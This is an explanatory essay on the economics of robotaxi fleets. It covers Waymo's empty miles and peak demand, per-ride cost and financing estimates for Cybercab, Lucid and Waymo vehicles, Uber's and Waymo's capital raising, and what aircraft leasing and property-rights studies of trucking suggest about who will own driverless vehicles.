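Some of the driving may not belong in these filings, which would weaken the expansion account. Truslow and Higgins write that before a company opens in a city, its cars drive hundreds of thousands of miles there to build the maps. The CPUC's reports are supposed to cover passenger service, and in July 2022 Waymo corrected the mileage in three of its pilot reports, which had included testing and driving for its own employees. The explanation therefore works only if the cars were available for service, or at least counted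 as available, while they drove in the new territory.

A change in reporting could account for a small part of the rise. Ars Technica (2026) reported in July that Waymo could not yet charge Californians for rides in the Ojai, and the CPUC takes separate filings for pilot and full commercial service. If the Ojai vans moved from pilot to commercial service in August, the summer commercial totals would include driving that the spring totals left out. The spring pilot files are only about 1 percent as long as the commercial ones, so there can't have been much driving to move.

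Waymo's figures for the fourth quarter are due on February 1, 2027. If the empty share falls as riders discover the new areas, expansion was probably the main cause. If it stays near 48 percent, Waymo more likely has too many cars for its riders.

Cars without a ride may be moving to where the next request is likely, which shortens pickups, so a high empty share does not prove waste. Hall describes a model by Zhang and Nie in which a city caps empty cruising. To meet the cap, platforms cut fares in the congested center, which attracts more trips and worsens traffic.

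### The peak problem

Large fleets benefit from density, but size doesn't help a fleet whose customers all want to travel at the same time. Demand for rides is highest in commuting hours, on weekend nights, in bad weather and around big events. The number of cars that a fleet of fixed size leaves idle the rest of the time depends on how steep those peaks are.

A hypothetical city needs 1,000 cars during four rush hours, 600 during another 12, and 200 during the eight overnight hours.

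| Robotaxis in the fleet | Average share of the day in use | Share of demand served |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 38% |
| 600 | 78% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 53% | 100% |

The last 400 cars would work only four hours a day. Staff need some of the other 20 hours to charge and clean the cars, but they don't need that many. A company twice as big, in a city with twice the demand, would need 2,000 cars at rush hour and would still use them 53 percent of the time.

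The company avoids this cost with human drivers, who start and stop work as demand changes. In a 2015 survey that Truslow and Higgins cite, 83 percent of Uber drivers worked fewer than 35 hours a week for the company, and more than half worked fewer than 15.

Peaks in demand already seem to strain robotaxi fleets. In San Francisco, Waymo's fares rise more at rush hour than Uber's or Lyft's, and in the early morning they are lower than the fares for human-driven cars. One would expect this from a company with the same number of cars at 5 a.m. and 5 p.m. In Austin in February 2026, riders waited about 30 percent longer for a Waymo than for a human driver on Uber, and about 120 percent longer for a Tesla.

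Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* shows that Waymo fulfilled 95 to 96 percent of ride requests in California in every quarter of 2025. But a quarterly average can hide shortages at busy times, such as Friday nights, and people who see a long wait or a high fare may never request a ride.

### Will human drivers stay to cover the peaks?

Truslow and Higgins forecast a lasting mix of robotaxis and human drivers because of this difference. They compare robotaxis to the power plants that run all day to meet a city's steady demand. A car with a driver costs the platform almost nothing when it isn't working, so it suits the few hours when demand is highest. A single app can then assign both. They point to bank tellers and supermarket cashiers, who are still at work decades after ATMs and self-checkout machines arrived, partly because they help at busy times.

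Truslow and Higgins draw on a model by Lian and van Ryzin, who found that in most plausible cases robotaxis would not fully replace human drivers, even if a robotaxi had the lower total cost. This is because a company pays for a robotaxi even when it sits idle. Truslow and Higgins call this "empirical research" in their conclusion, but it is a theoretical result that depends on the model's assumptions about costs and how readily drivers respond to fares.

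Lyft funded the paper, though the Eno Center kept editorial control. Lyft's business depends on human drivers, and it would gain from the paper's main recommendation, that policymakers and platforms should work to preserve mixed networks. That is a good reason to discount the paper's more enthusiastic claims, such as that mixed networks are best for riders, drivers and cities alike. The peak argument follows from uneven demand and a fixed number of cars, so it doesn't depend on trusting Lyft.

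How long it holds depends mostly on the price of the cars. A company will buy a robotaxi for rush hour alone once four hours of fares a day cover the cost of owning it, so as cars get cheaper, companies will buy enough to serve more of the peak. In the invented city, a company with cheap enough cars would buy all 1,000 and leave them idle nearly half the time. Truslow and Higgins acknowledge that household-owned self-driving cars could also take over the drivers' role if their owners sent them out when fares were high.

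The drivers may also leave before the robotaxis can replace them. Robotaxis take the steady daytime trips first, and full-time drivers depend on those trips. Truslow and Higgins cite data showing that between 2024 and 2025, drivers' trips per hour fell faster in San Francisco and Los Angeles than in the country as a whole. Trips per hour rose in Austin and Phoenix, where Uber's app had offered both robotaxis and cars with human drivers. But robotaxis had a much smaller share of the market in those two cities than in San Francisco, so the shared app may not be the reason. Part-time drivers who work only the busy hours have less to lose, and if enough of them stay, drivers will still own many of the cars in service at those hours.

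## What does a robotaxi cost, and who can raise the money?

The cheaper robotaxis are, the more of them a company can afford to leave parked between rush hours. Price also affects who can own them, and a common argument for concentration is that only large companies will buy robotaxis because ordinary people cannot afford them.

That argument is easier to test if we separate per-car costs from the costs of opening a city and developing a driving system, because a small owner may be able to rent depot space and software instead of paying for them outright.

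### The cost of one car

Tesla charges individuals $29,990 before taxes for the Cybercab, plus a required $299 a month for the driving software, with the first month included, according to Potter's *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory*. No Tesla has ever cost less, according to Levin's *Tesla Opens Cybercab Orders To 'Select Customers' At $29,990*. The average new car in the United States costs around $50,000.

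Tesla saves money by relying on cameras, while most of its rivals also use lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. But lidar doesn't have to make a car expensive. In 2024 Baidu put the price of its RT6 robotaxi, which has several lidar units, at about $28,000.

The Lucid robotaxi costs more. Khosrowshahi said in Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that the car could cost $70,000 to $80,000, but he didn't say whether that covers the sensors and computers. Waymo hasn't published what its cars cost. The Jaguar listed for more than $70,000 before Waymo added its equipment, so $150,000 is a reasonable guess for the finished car.

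Operators don't publish their running costs per car either, but Waymo's California filings help with a rough estimate. Its cars drove about eight miles per ride in the third quarter of 2026, nearly half of those miles without a passenger, and the owner pays for electricity and tires on all eight.

| Cost | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla Cybercab | $29,990 | Company price |
| Baidu RT6 | About $28,000 | Company statement, 2024 |
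| Lucid robotaxi | $70,000–80,000 | Company statement |
| Waymo's Jaguar, equipped | $150,000 | Guess |
| Driving software, Cybercab | $3,588 a year | Company price |
| Insurance | $6,000 a year | Guess |
| Electricity | $0.50–1.00 a ride | Guess, from Waymo's mileage |
| Repairs and tires | $0.80 a ride | Estimate, at 10 cents a mile |
| Cleaning | $0.40 a ride | Guess, at $10 a day |
| Remote help | $0.15 a ride | Guess, from Waymo's filings |

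The electricity figure assumes a car uses 0.3 to 0.4 kilowatt-hours a mile, at 20 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. Waymo's staff helped a stopped car 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. If each case takes five minutes of a worker who costs $40 an hour, remote help costs about 13 cents a ride. That excludes customer service and any staff who watch the cars when nothing is wrong.

The four running costs total about $2 a ride. Insurance is the least certain figure in the table, because insurers have little experience with driverless cars owned by individuals.

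### From yearly costs to the cost of a ride

The cost of a ride depends on how many rides share the cost of the car:

cost per ride = (K·a + F)/(365·r) + v

Here K is the price of the vehicle and a is the capital charge rate, the fraction of that price the owner must recover each year. F is total fixed yearly fees, r is the number of rides per day, and v is every other cost of a ride, such as electricity and cleaning.

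The capital charge covers both the loss of the car's value and the return that lenders or investors expect. For a car that earns interest rate i for its financiers and is worthless after n years, the rate is

a = i / (1 − (1 + i)⁻ⁿ).

At 9 percent over seven years, a comes to 0.199, or roughly 0.2.

With a = 0.2, a Cybercab costs its owner $5,998 a year in capital and $3,588 in software fees, for a total of $9,586, or $26.26 a day. That comes to $5.25 a ride at five rides a day, and $1.09 at 24 rides a day, which is about what Waymo's cars average in California. A commercial owner would also need insurance, which at the guessed $6,000 a year would raise the cost per ride to $8.54 and $1.78.

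If an owner keeps a Cybercab long enough, the software costs more than the car. Potter calculates that a Cybercab would cost about $65,600 over ten years at today's prices, including $35,600 for the software subscription. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has called the subscription fee too high, according to TechRadar's *You can now buy your own Tesla Cybercab*. Cutting it to $150 a month would save the owner 98 cents a ride at five rides a day and 20 cents a ride at 24 rides a day.

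The next table varies the price of the car and the interest rate. It uses Tesla's software fee for every car, although the license for another company's driving system could cost more, and it excludes insurance and running costs. Interest rates of 5, 9 and 15 percent give capital charges of 0.173, 0.2 and 0.24.

| Price of car | Rides per day | 5% interest | 9% interest | 15% interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
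| $29,990 | 5 | $4.81 | $5.25 | $5.91 |
| $29,990 | 24 | $1.00 | $1.09 | $1.23 |
| $75,000 | 5 | $9.08 | $10.19 | $11.83 |
| $75,000 | 24 | $1.89 | $2.12 | $2.46 |
| $150,000 | 5 | $16.19 | $18.40 | $21.69 |
| $150,000 | 24 | $3.37 | $3.83 | $4.52 |

For every car in the table, going from five rides a day to 24 lowers the cost per ride far more than cutting the interest rate from 15 percent to 5. An investor with expensive credit and a busy Cybercab has a lower cost per ride than a giant company with cheap credit and a rarely used one. Cheap borrowing matters most for an expensive car that gets few rides, and few people would want to own such a car.

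The table somewhat understates the cost of busy cars because it assumes every car lasts seven years. At eight miles a ride, a car that gives 24 rides a day covers about 70,000 miles a year. If it wears out at 300,000 miles, it lasts a little over four years. At 9 percent interest, the capital charge then rises to about 0.29, and the Cybercab's cost per ride rises from $1.09 to $1.41. That is still about a quarter of the cost per ride at five rides a day.

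### How many rides a day an owner needs

An owner breaks even when the fare, after the dispatch platform's commission, equals the cost of the ride. With fare p and commission rate c,

p·(1 − c) = (K·a + F)/(365·r) + v.

Solving for the number of rides gives

r = (K·a + F) / (365·(p·(1 − c) − v)).

If the fare after commission is no more than v, the owner loses money on every trip and no number of rides is enough.

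The break-even figures below use the $2 running cost, $6,000 of insurance, and a 20 percent commission, which is about what Uber keeps. Tesla could charge Cybercab owners a different commission.

| Fare | $29,990 car | $75,000 car | $150,000 car |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | 5.6 rides a day | 8.9 | 14.3 |
| $9 | 8.2 | 13.0 | 20.9 |
| $6 | 15.3 | 24.1 | 38.7 |

At $12 a ride, an owner could earn a living from a Cybercab that gives far fewer rides than Waymo's cars do. Halving the fare nearly triples the number of rides the owner needs, because the running costs of each ride stay the same. At $6, the $75,000 car needs 24 rides a day, which is the average for Waymo's cars. Small owners can therefore earn a living while fares stay near what a human driver must charge. If large fleets competed fares down toward their own costs, small owners would need to keep their cars as busy as the fleets' cars.

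Khosrowshahi told analysts in August that daily trips per robotaxi on Uber are often in the mid-20s to low 30s. He was promoting Uber's platform, but the range is plausible given the other fleets' figures. An owner whose Cybercab got that many bookings would break even at a $6 fare.

### Is the car too expensive for individuals?

Many individuals could probably afford a $30,000 robotaxi, since millions of households already borrow more than that for cars that produce no income.

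People have also borrowed far more for the right to carry passengers. In 2014 New York taxi medallions sold for more than $1 million each, and many of the buyers were individual drivers. Lenders financed these purchases because they expected fares to repay the loans. As ride-hailing took customers from cabs, medallion prices fell below $200,000 within a few years, and many owner-drivers went bankrupt. The high price didn't keep individuals out, but with only one asset they couldn't absorb the loss.

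A single robotaxi carries the same kind of risk. A crash that keeps it off the road for a month costs its owner a twelfth of the year's fares, while an owner of 1,000 cars can expect a fairly steady number to be under repair. But a thousand investors with one share each in a 1,000-car fund would have the same protection, because it comes from pooling the cars.

Pooling cars doesn't help when they all lose value together. Lambert (2026), in *If a Tesla Cybercab fleet were profitable, Tesla wouldn't sell you one*, describes the Dutch leasing company MisterGreen, which bought more than 4,000 Teslas because it believed they would hold their value and later earn money as robotaxis. Tesla cut its new-car prices over two years, and used Teslas lost value about three times as fast as other used cars. MisterGreen went bankrupt. Its cars never worked as robotaxis, so we can learn little about fares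 from the case, but it is good evidence that a manufacturer's pricing can ruin even a large owner.

The same could happen to a Cybercab owner on a smaller scale. An owner who expects to sell the car for $15,000 after three years but gets $6,000 loses an extra $3,000 a year. That adds $1.64 to the cost of each ride at five rides a day, or 34 cents at 24 rides a day.

Lambert argues more broadly that Tesla would keep the Cybercabs for itself if running them were profitable. Musk said in 2019 that owners could make up to $30,000 a year in gross profit per car on Tesla's network. Since then, no owner of an ordinary Tesla has been able to run it as a robotaxi. Tesla began asking businesses about buying Cybercab fleets in September 2026.

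If Tesla sells robotaxis, that alone doesn't show that the cars lose money, because companies often sell machines that make money for the buyer. Boeing sells airliners because running an airline is a different business, and a manufacturer may prefer a certain profit now to an uncertain one later. Unlike Boeing, though, Tesla already runs a service with its own machines and knows better than any buyer how much a car earns. It could keep the cities where the cars do best and sell into the others, so buyers would be right to ask for earnings records first.

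### Where size really lowers costs

Costs per city are harder to estimate because no operator publishes them. Mapping seems cheap. Driving 300,000 miles to map a city would cost $600,000 in wages, at 20 miles an hour and $40 an hour for the driver.

Permits cost little in fees but can take a long time, as when Waymo waited about seven months for California's permission to expand.

A robotaxi company needs more chargers as its fleet grows. A Waymo car in California uses around 60 kilowatt-hours to drive its 170 miles a day. A fast charger that delivers 1,000 kilowatt-hours a day could serve 16 or 17 such cars, so 1,000 cars would need about 60 chargers. At a guess of $150,000 each, including installation, these would cost $9 million, or $9,000 per car. A company with 2,000 cars would pay about the same per car. Larger fleets have an advantage in costs that don't rise in proportion to the number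 of cars, such as local managers, a night shift at the depot and work with the city's police and fire departments.

Developing the driving system costs far more, and that cost is about the same whether 1,000 cars use the software or 100,000. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on its robotaxi company Cruise before closing the service in December 2024. Alphabet reports Waymo's results together with those of several smaller ventures, and the group lost $4.4 billion in 2024.

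Adding both to the formula gives

cost per ride = (K·a + F + C/n + D/N)/(365·r) + v.

C is the yearly fixed cost of serving a city with n cars, and D is the yearly cost of the driving system for a developer whose software runs N cars. For the developer's own cars, F doesn't include a license fee because D replaces it. The table assumes 24 rides per car per day. C and D are both guesses, and the guess for D is below the loss of Alphabet's group.

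| Yearly cost | Cars that share it | Cost per ride |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million for a city | 50 | $11.42 |
| | 500 | $1.14 |
| | 2,000 | $0.29 |
| $3 billion for a driving system | 4,500 | $76.10 |
| | 20,000 | $17.12 |
| | 120,000 | $2.85 |

On these guesses, a company gets most of the savings from size within a city with its first few hundred cars, and growing from 500 cars to 2,000 saves it 85 cents a ride. The driving system would still cost $17 a ride if Waymo reached its target of 20,000 cars. Size therefore matters far more to the company that develops the software than to one that only runs cars.

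A small owner can avoid both problems by renting. Avomo, Moove and Oro already run depots for cars that belong to someone else, and an owner of ten cars who uses a depot with 1,000 shares its fixed costs with the owners of the other 990. The contractor adds a profit margin, as any landlord would. Truslow and Higgins expect that people who own self-driving cars will subscribe to remote assistance and digital maps, and Tesla's $299 a month is an early price for a driving-software subscription. How much owners can save by renting depends on how many companies offer the service. Depot work attracts many companies, including car-rental groups, but owners have few driving systems to choose from, and the makers of those systems can make demands through contract terms as well as price.

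Developers also gain when outsiders buy cars, because each one adds to N without the developer paying for it. The cost of software is therefore a strong reason to expect few driving systems, and also a reason for their makers to let other people own the cars.

### Who makes money now

The companies with the software are still losing money. Pony AI had not turned a profit by the third quarter of 2026. It announced in November 2025 that its newest robotaxi model covered its own costs in Guangzhou at 23 rides a day. That calculation includes the vehicle and its running costs but not the research behind the driving system, which is D in the formula.

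Uber is profitable, but almost none of its profit comes from robotaxis. Its ride business had an operating margin of 7.6 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Uber's *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026) reports that over the previous 12 months the company had $10.1 billion in free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment in equipment. Khosrowshahi said robotaxis make up less than half a percent of Uber's trips.

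### Waymo borrows

Until October 2026, Waymo paid for its growth with money from Alphabet and outside shareholders, including $16 billion in February at a valuation of $126 billion. In October it took out its first loan, for $5 billion. According to Dina, Waymo first sought a little over $3 billion, and ten more lenders joined the three that led the loan. Among them were Capital Group, T. Rowe Price, Fidelity and Franklin Templeton, which invest the savings of millions of people.

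Bloomberg reported that the loan's interest rate was 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark, and TMTPost's *Waymo据悉拟首次举债融资超30亿美元，Pimco、黑石等参与* had reported in September that no agency was expected to rate it. If the benchmark is 4 percent, Waymo pays 9.25 percent, more than many Americans with good credit pay on a new-car loan. The comparison isn't quite fair, since a household repays its car loan from wages and Waymo must repay from a business that still loses money. But it shows that a large robotaxi company doesn't automatically borrow more cheaply than an individual.

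On the same assumption, interest comes to about $463 million a year. That is $11.73 a ride with 4,500 cars each giving 24 rides a day, and $2.64 a ride with 20,000 cars. Waymo can carry the debt comfortably only if it grows roughly as planned.

Waymo plans to add 16,000 cars, partly with this loan. They would cost $1.2 billion at $75,000 each and $2.4 billion at $150,000. Even the higher figure is less than half the loan. The rest could pay for depots and chargers, operating losses, or expansion abroad.

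A small competitor could borrow to buy ten cars, since a lender can judge whether they will earn enough to cover their cost. It would find it very hard to borrow several billion dollars to cover years of losses while it developed a driving system. Easier access to capital therefore helps large companies mostly in developing software.

### Uber buys

Uber built its ride business without buying many cars, but robotaxis have changed that. In April 2026, the Financial Times reported that Uber was on track to spend more than $7.5 billion on robotaxi fleets and more than $2.5 billion on shares in their developers over the next few years, according to Channels TV's *Uber Ramps Up Robotaxis Push With $10bn Commitment* (2026). Reuters could not verify the report at the time, according to The Business Standard's *Uber commits $10 billion to robotaxis in strategy shift*, but Uber gave the same combined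 total in August.

Uber and the newspaper describe the planned spending differently. Balaji Krishnamurthy, Uber's finance chief, said the part not invested in shares would support fleet operations, real estate, and carmakers that need purchase commitments before they build. Some of the $7.5 billion would therefore go to depots, and some may be a promise to buy cars that an outside investor ends up owning, so the total overstates what Uber will spend on cars of its own.

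Uber also reported that its partners had committed about 120,000 vehicles to its network over the coming years, 18 times the number of robotaxis in the United States. At $75,000 each, they would cost $9 billion, more than Uber's fleet budget. Deployment is much slower. The November headline of ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026) gives a figure of more than 2,000 autonomous cars by 2027, and 2,000 is less than 2 percent of the commitments.

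Uber wants outside investors to fund the rest. Krishnamurthy said the company was working with financial firms on ways for them to invest, so that its own money would go further. Uber's stakes in developers already work this way. He said developers had raised another $2.50 from other investors for every dollar Uber put in. In return for its investment, Uber gets an early place in line for a developer's cars.

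The same investor can also back several of the companies involved in a robotaxi. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund backs Lucid and is also a large shareholder in Uber. Khosrowshahi mentioned the connection to reassure analysts who doubted that Lucid could deliver. With shared investors, counting the companies involved can overstate the number of separate interests.

### What aircraft leasing shows

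Airlines have long flown planes they don't own. Leasing companies own about half of the world's airliners, and the largest, AerCap, owns more planes than any airline flies.

In a common arrangement called a sale and leaseback, an airline orders a plane, sells it to a leasing company on delivery and rents it back for several years. The airline pays a fixed rent and the costs of crew, fuel and maintenance. It chooses the routes, sets the fares and keeps whatever revenue is left. The leasing company owns the plane and collects the rent. When the lease ends, it gets the plane back and must sell it or find another airline to rent it.

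Leasing lets financiers own most of an industry's equipment without running the industry, and it lets an operator grow large without buying its own machines. It also lets a new airline start with a few rented planes and enough money for the deposits, and a robotaxi company could start the same way with cars.

Leasing companies are willing to own planes because many airlines fly the same models. If one airline fails, the owner can take back the plane and lease it to another, and an international treaty, the Cape Town Convention, makes that easier in the countries that apply it. A robotaxi is much harder to place with another operator. Its driving system works only in mapped cities and only while the developer supports it. A Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so if Tesla withdrew the software, the owner would have a car that nobody could drive. The Lucid is better collateral because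 it still has a driver's seat and could be sold as an ordinary SUV.

Aircraft owners have also found that legal title can be worth little when somebody else has the machine. In 2022, after Western sanctions forced leasing companies to end their contracts with Russian airlines, the airlines kept more than 400 leased planes. The owners still had legal title but had to write off billions of dollars and pursue their insurers in court. A robotaxi's owner is unlikely to face anything so dramatic, but will depend just as much on whoever controls the car.

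Lenders can ask for protection against this, such as a developer's promise to keep supporting the software if the fleet operator fails, or a manufacturer's promise to buy the car back at a set price. A fund that orders 5,000 cars has a better chance of getting such terms than someone who orders one. If developers refuse to offer them to anyone, outside investors will want a higher return, and the developers will have to own more of the cars themselves.

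## Once nobody drives, is there still a reason for the user to own the vehicle?

Financing determines who can buy a vehicle, but it doesn't explain why so many truckers have owned the trucks they drive. Economists who study trucking think one important reason is care, because a driver who owns the truck pays for the damage from hard driving and an employee doesn't. A vehicle that drives itself removes that reason, but that doesn't mean a few companies will own the vehicles instead.

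### The right to decide what the contract leaves out

Because a contract can't easily cover everything, Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, define ownership as residual control, the right to decide what the contract leaves open. In their example, a publisher orders a set number of copies of a book from a printer and then wants more, but the contract has no clause on a second printing. Whoever owns the press decides whether to print more, and a printer who owns it can hold out for a higher price.

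People put less effort into producing a gain when they expect to give up much of it in later bargaining. Owning the asset strengthens the owner's bargaining position and encourages the owner's effort, but it weakens the other party's position. Grossman and Hart therefore expect one firm to buy another only when gaining control raises the productivity of the buyer's managers more than losing control lowers the productivity of the seller's.

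*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) extends the theory to many people and assets. In one example, a chef on a yacht can spend 100 learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to one rich customer and nothing to anyone else. They can't agree on a price in advance, so the 240 is later split equally among everyone whose cooperation the meal requires. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef, skipper and customer must all agree, so the chef expects only 80 and doesn't learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef can work with any skipper and splits the gain only with the customer, so the chef expects 120 and learns it.

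Several rules follow from their model. If only one person's investment matters, that person should own all the assets. If an asset is useless without a particular person, that person should own it, even if they, like the customer, invest nothing. Assets that are useless without each other, such as a truck's engine and chassis, should have the same owner, and unrelated assets should have separate owners. Outsiders should generally have no control.

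The rules concern control rather than residual income, and control isn't always worth having. According to a VoxEU account of Hart's work, the freedom to shop around is worth more when contracts have no gaps and nobody has made an investment that pays off with only one partner.

### Why some truckers own their trucks

*Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (Baker and Hubbard, 2004) applies this theory to trucks. Until the late 1980s, a trucking company knew little about how an employee drove once the truck had left. A steady, moderate speed causes the least wear, but a driver may prefer to speed, take a long break and still arrive on time. Longer trips give drivers more opportunity to do this. Drivers who own their trucks pay for the wear themselves, so they have a reason to drive steadily.

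The drawback is that a driver who owns the truck can refuse a load. A dispatcher, who assigns trucks to loads, often arranges the return load while the truck is still on its way out. An employee who refuses that load can only quit and find another way home, but an owner can drive away with the truck. The industry calls the owner's right to refuse "no forced dispatch." Dispatchers may therefore stop arranging urgent but profitable loads, and drivers may waste time looking for other loads to use as leverage.

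Drivers could in principle keep their trucks and sign away the right to refuse hauls. Baker and Hubbard say such arrangements don't exist in trucking, because a company that controlled a truck without bearing its loss of value would send it on the hauls that are hardest on the engine.

If this is right, drivers should own a larger share of the trucks used on long hauls, where care is harder to check, and of those that rarely find a return load, such as logging trucks. The 1987 figures fit both predictions. Owners drove 21 percent of the trucks that usually worked more than 200 miles from base, compared with 12 percent of those that worked 50 to 200 miles away. They also drove 18 percent of the trucks whose trailers seldom carry return loads, compared with 14 percent of the others.

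### What happened when companies could watch their drivers

On-board computers let companies see how their trucks were driven. The simplest type, a trip recorder, cost about $500 in 1992 and stored the truck's speed, braking and fuel use for the company to read afterward. Systems costing $3,000 to $4,000 could also report the truck's location and carry messages during the trip. Almost no trucks had either type in 1987, and about a fifth did by 1992.

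Baker and Hubbard used Census Bureau surveys of truck owners, which covered 19,308 tractors (the front halves of tractor-trailers) in 1987 and 35,204 in 1992. The share of tractors driven by their owners fell by about 30 percent between the two surveys.

| Usual distance from base | Owner-driven, 1987 | Owner-driven, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 miles | 8.4% | 4.5% |
| 50–200 miles | 11.8% | 9.1% |
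| Over 200 miles | 21.1% | 13.9% |
| All tractors | 14.6% | 10.1% |

In 1992, trucks with computers were about 11 percentage points more likely to have a company driver than trucks without them. That comparison can't show that computers caused the difference, because companies have more reason to monitor employees than to monitor drivers who own their trucks.

The surveys didn't follow the same trucks over time, so Baker and Hubbard grouped them into narrow segments by home state, cargo, trailer and distance. One segment was long-distance food hauls in refrigerated vans from California. They then checked whether driver ownership fell most in the segments that adopted the most computers. For each segment they estimated

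ln(s₉₂/(1 − s₉₂)) − ln(s₈₇/(1 − s₈₇)) = γ·d + other factors,

where s is the share of trucks with company drivers and d is the share with computers in 1992. A positive γ means that computers went with a shift toward company drivers. Because the equation compares changes, any permanent difference between segments cancels out.

In the 426 segments that had both kinds of driver in both years, γ was 0.53, with a standard error of 0.27. If a segment went from no computers to computers on 20 percent of its trucks, its owner-driven share fell by about 8 percent, or 15 percent on long hauls. Baker and Hubbard also ran the test on all 3,676 segments that had trucks in both years, after pulling the shares in small segments toward the average for their distance. For the same increase in computer use, the share then fell by 13 percent overall and 17 percent on long hauls.

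Driver ownership could still have fallen for other reasons in the segments that bought computers, so Baker and Hubbard predicted computer use from the type of cargo. Companies that haul chemicals, for example, may install computers to satisfy insurers, a reason unrelated to who owns the truck. By this method, computers account for about half of the fall in driver ownership, compared with about a quarter by the simpler method. The cargo method assumes that, without computers, driver ownership would have changed at the same rate for every cargo in otherwise similar segments.

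As the theory predicts, computers reduced driver ownership more on long hauls and where trucks could expect return loads. The return-load difference became too imprecise to rely on when Baker and Hubbard used cargo to predict computer use. The long-haul difference held up better, but it wasn't statistically significant in every version of the analysis.

### How solid is the result?

Some of the evidence fits less well. Driver ownership fell most in proportion, by nearly half, on trips under 50 miles, where only about 7 percent of company drivers' trucks had computers. Something besides computers must have been reducing it there. On these trips, the segments with more computers even moved toward driver ownership. Baker and Hubbard attribute this to grouping trucks into segments, since a segment where careful driving matters may use computers on some trucks and owner-drivers on others. Individual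 short-haul trucks do show the expected pattern, which supports their explanation.

A more serious weakness is in an appendix, where Baker and Hubbard estimate the effect in percentage points instead of odds. The estimate is 0.043 for the 426 mixed segments, with a standard error just as large, and 0.025 for all segments, with a standard error of 0.017. Neither is clearly different from zero, and on either estimate computers would account for only about a tenth of the fall. Baker and Hubbard point out that nearly half of all segments had no owner-drivers in either year, so the owner-driver share there couldn't fall. This may explain the low estimate for all segments, but not the one for the mixed segments. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size.

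They also checked fuel use, since careful driving saves fuel. On long hauls in 1992, company drivers with trip recorders got 0.29 more miles per gallon than those without computers. Among owner-drivers the gain was 0.13, presumably from better maintenance, because they already had reason to drive well. The remaining 0.16 is about what an aerodynamic hood saves, and was worth $620 a year for a truck that covered 100,000 miles with fuel at $1 a gallon.

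That difference is only weakly significant, and there was none with the more expensive computers. Without any computer, long-haul owner-drivers got no better mileage than company drivers, although the theory starts from the premise that owners drive more carefully. Companies may already have kept employees off the trips where careless driving would cost the most, which would hide the owners' advantage.

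In preliminary work on 1997 data, computers had a smaller overall effect on driver ownership than in earlier data. Baker and Hubbard attribute this to the type of computer that companies were buying, since few added trip recorders after 1992.

### Most truckers already drove someone else's truck

Economists used to cite trucks as a standard example of equipment that its users should own. *Why aren't all Truck Drivers Owner‐Operators?* (Nickerson and Silverman, 2003) reports that owner-drivers did less than a third of large interstate carriers' trucking in 1991. That share had changed little since the industry was deregulated.

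Baker and Hubbard's lower figures include tractors that belonged to companies hauling their own goods. These made up roughly half of all tractors, and none were driven by their owners. Without them, the owner-driven share was about 29 percent in 1987 and 22 percent in 1992.

Nickerson and Silverman studied 354 trucking firms and propose that a problem on one haul can disrupt the rest of a carrier's business. If an owner-driver's badly maintained truck breaks down, the driver loses a day's income, but the carrier may miss the next pickup and lose a customer. Since a contract can't easily specify how well to maintain a truck, the carrier is better off owning it. Nickerson and Silverman also found evidence that carriers tend to own unusual vehicles, which have fewer alternative uses.

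Trucking companies had good reasons to own trucks before they could monitor drivers closely. Some of those reasons also apply to robotaxis. A ride service can lose a customer over a dirty or broken-down car, whoever owns it.

### Without a driver

On-board computers made driver ownership less useful, and a driving system removes its purpose. In Baker and Hubbard's terms, the benefit of having the driver own the truck disappears because the system drives the same way whoever owns the vehicle. The cost disappears too, because nobody in the cab can refuse a load or use the truck as leverage.

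Monitoring alone may not be enough to shift car ownership from drivers to platforms. Ride-hailing apps have tracked drivers' trips by phone for years, yet many drivers still use their own cars. They often need a car anyway, and the platform saves the cost of buying one, but this arrangement ends when there is no driver.

A passenger can still spill coffee on the seat, but a camera and a cleaning fee can discourage that without making the passenger an owner. Careful driving will no longer be a reason for households to own a car, though they have other reasons to keep one.

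### An owner who never sees the vehicle

Monitoring also makes it safer to own a vehicle from far away. Before on-board computers, a dentist who bought a truck and hired a driver could find out little about how the driver treated it, which she could have learned from a trip recorder. With a driverless truck, she could read a record of every mile and would have no driver to supervise. At least as far as care is concerned, she could own one truck as safely as a company owns a thousand. The theory therefore predicts that people who don't use the vehicles will own them, but it doesn't predict that there will be few owners.

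Hart and Moore's rule on unrelated assets further supports having many owners, since two trucks that can each operate profitably without the other don't need the same owner. Holmstrom (1999), in *The Firm As A Subeconomy*, treats this as a flaw in the theory. He argues that, taken literally, it explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do, because its logic suggests that each asset should be owned separately. The theory is therefore a poor basis for predicting a few giant fleets.

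The trucking evidence points partly the other way. When monitoring improved, work moved from owner-drivers to carriers, and Baker and Hubbard concluded that this produced larger firms. But their survey data only distinguish drivers who owned their trucks from drivers who didn't. If a dentist had leased her truck to a carrier that supplied the driver, the truck would have counted as company-driven. The data therefore measure the decline of driver ownership well, but they don't show how many people or companies owned the other trucks.

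If the dentist kept the right to withdraw her truck whenever she liked, she could cause a carrier the same trouble as an owner-driver. Carriers would want her to give up that right, and she would want protection against overuse. Good records make such a deal easier because she could charge by the mile, with a higher rate for heavy loads or steep roads. It could then become practical for one party to control a truck while another bears its loss of value, an arrangement that Baker and Hubbard never found in trucking.

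Hart and Moore's yacht example helps show who should control a robotaxi. Suppose a fleet company can spend 100 to learn a city's travel patterns, which would add 240 to the car's earnings, and only one developer's software can drive the car. If an outside investor controls the car, the fleet company must split the gain with the investor and the developer. It would get 80, less than the 100 it would spend, so it doesn't invest. If the fleet company or the developer controls the car, only those two split the gain. The fleet company would then get 120, so it invests.

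Hart and Moore's rule that a party indispensable to an asset should own it favors the developer. A Cybercab needs Tesla's software, so by that rule Tesla should control it. Because there are few developers, control could become concentrated even if legal ownership didn't. The argument is weaker for a Lucid, which a person can still drive.

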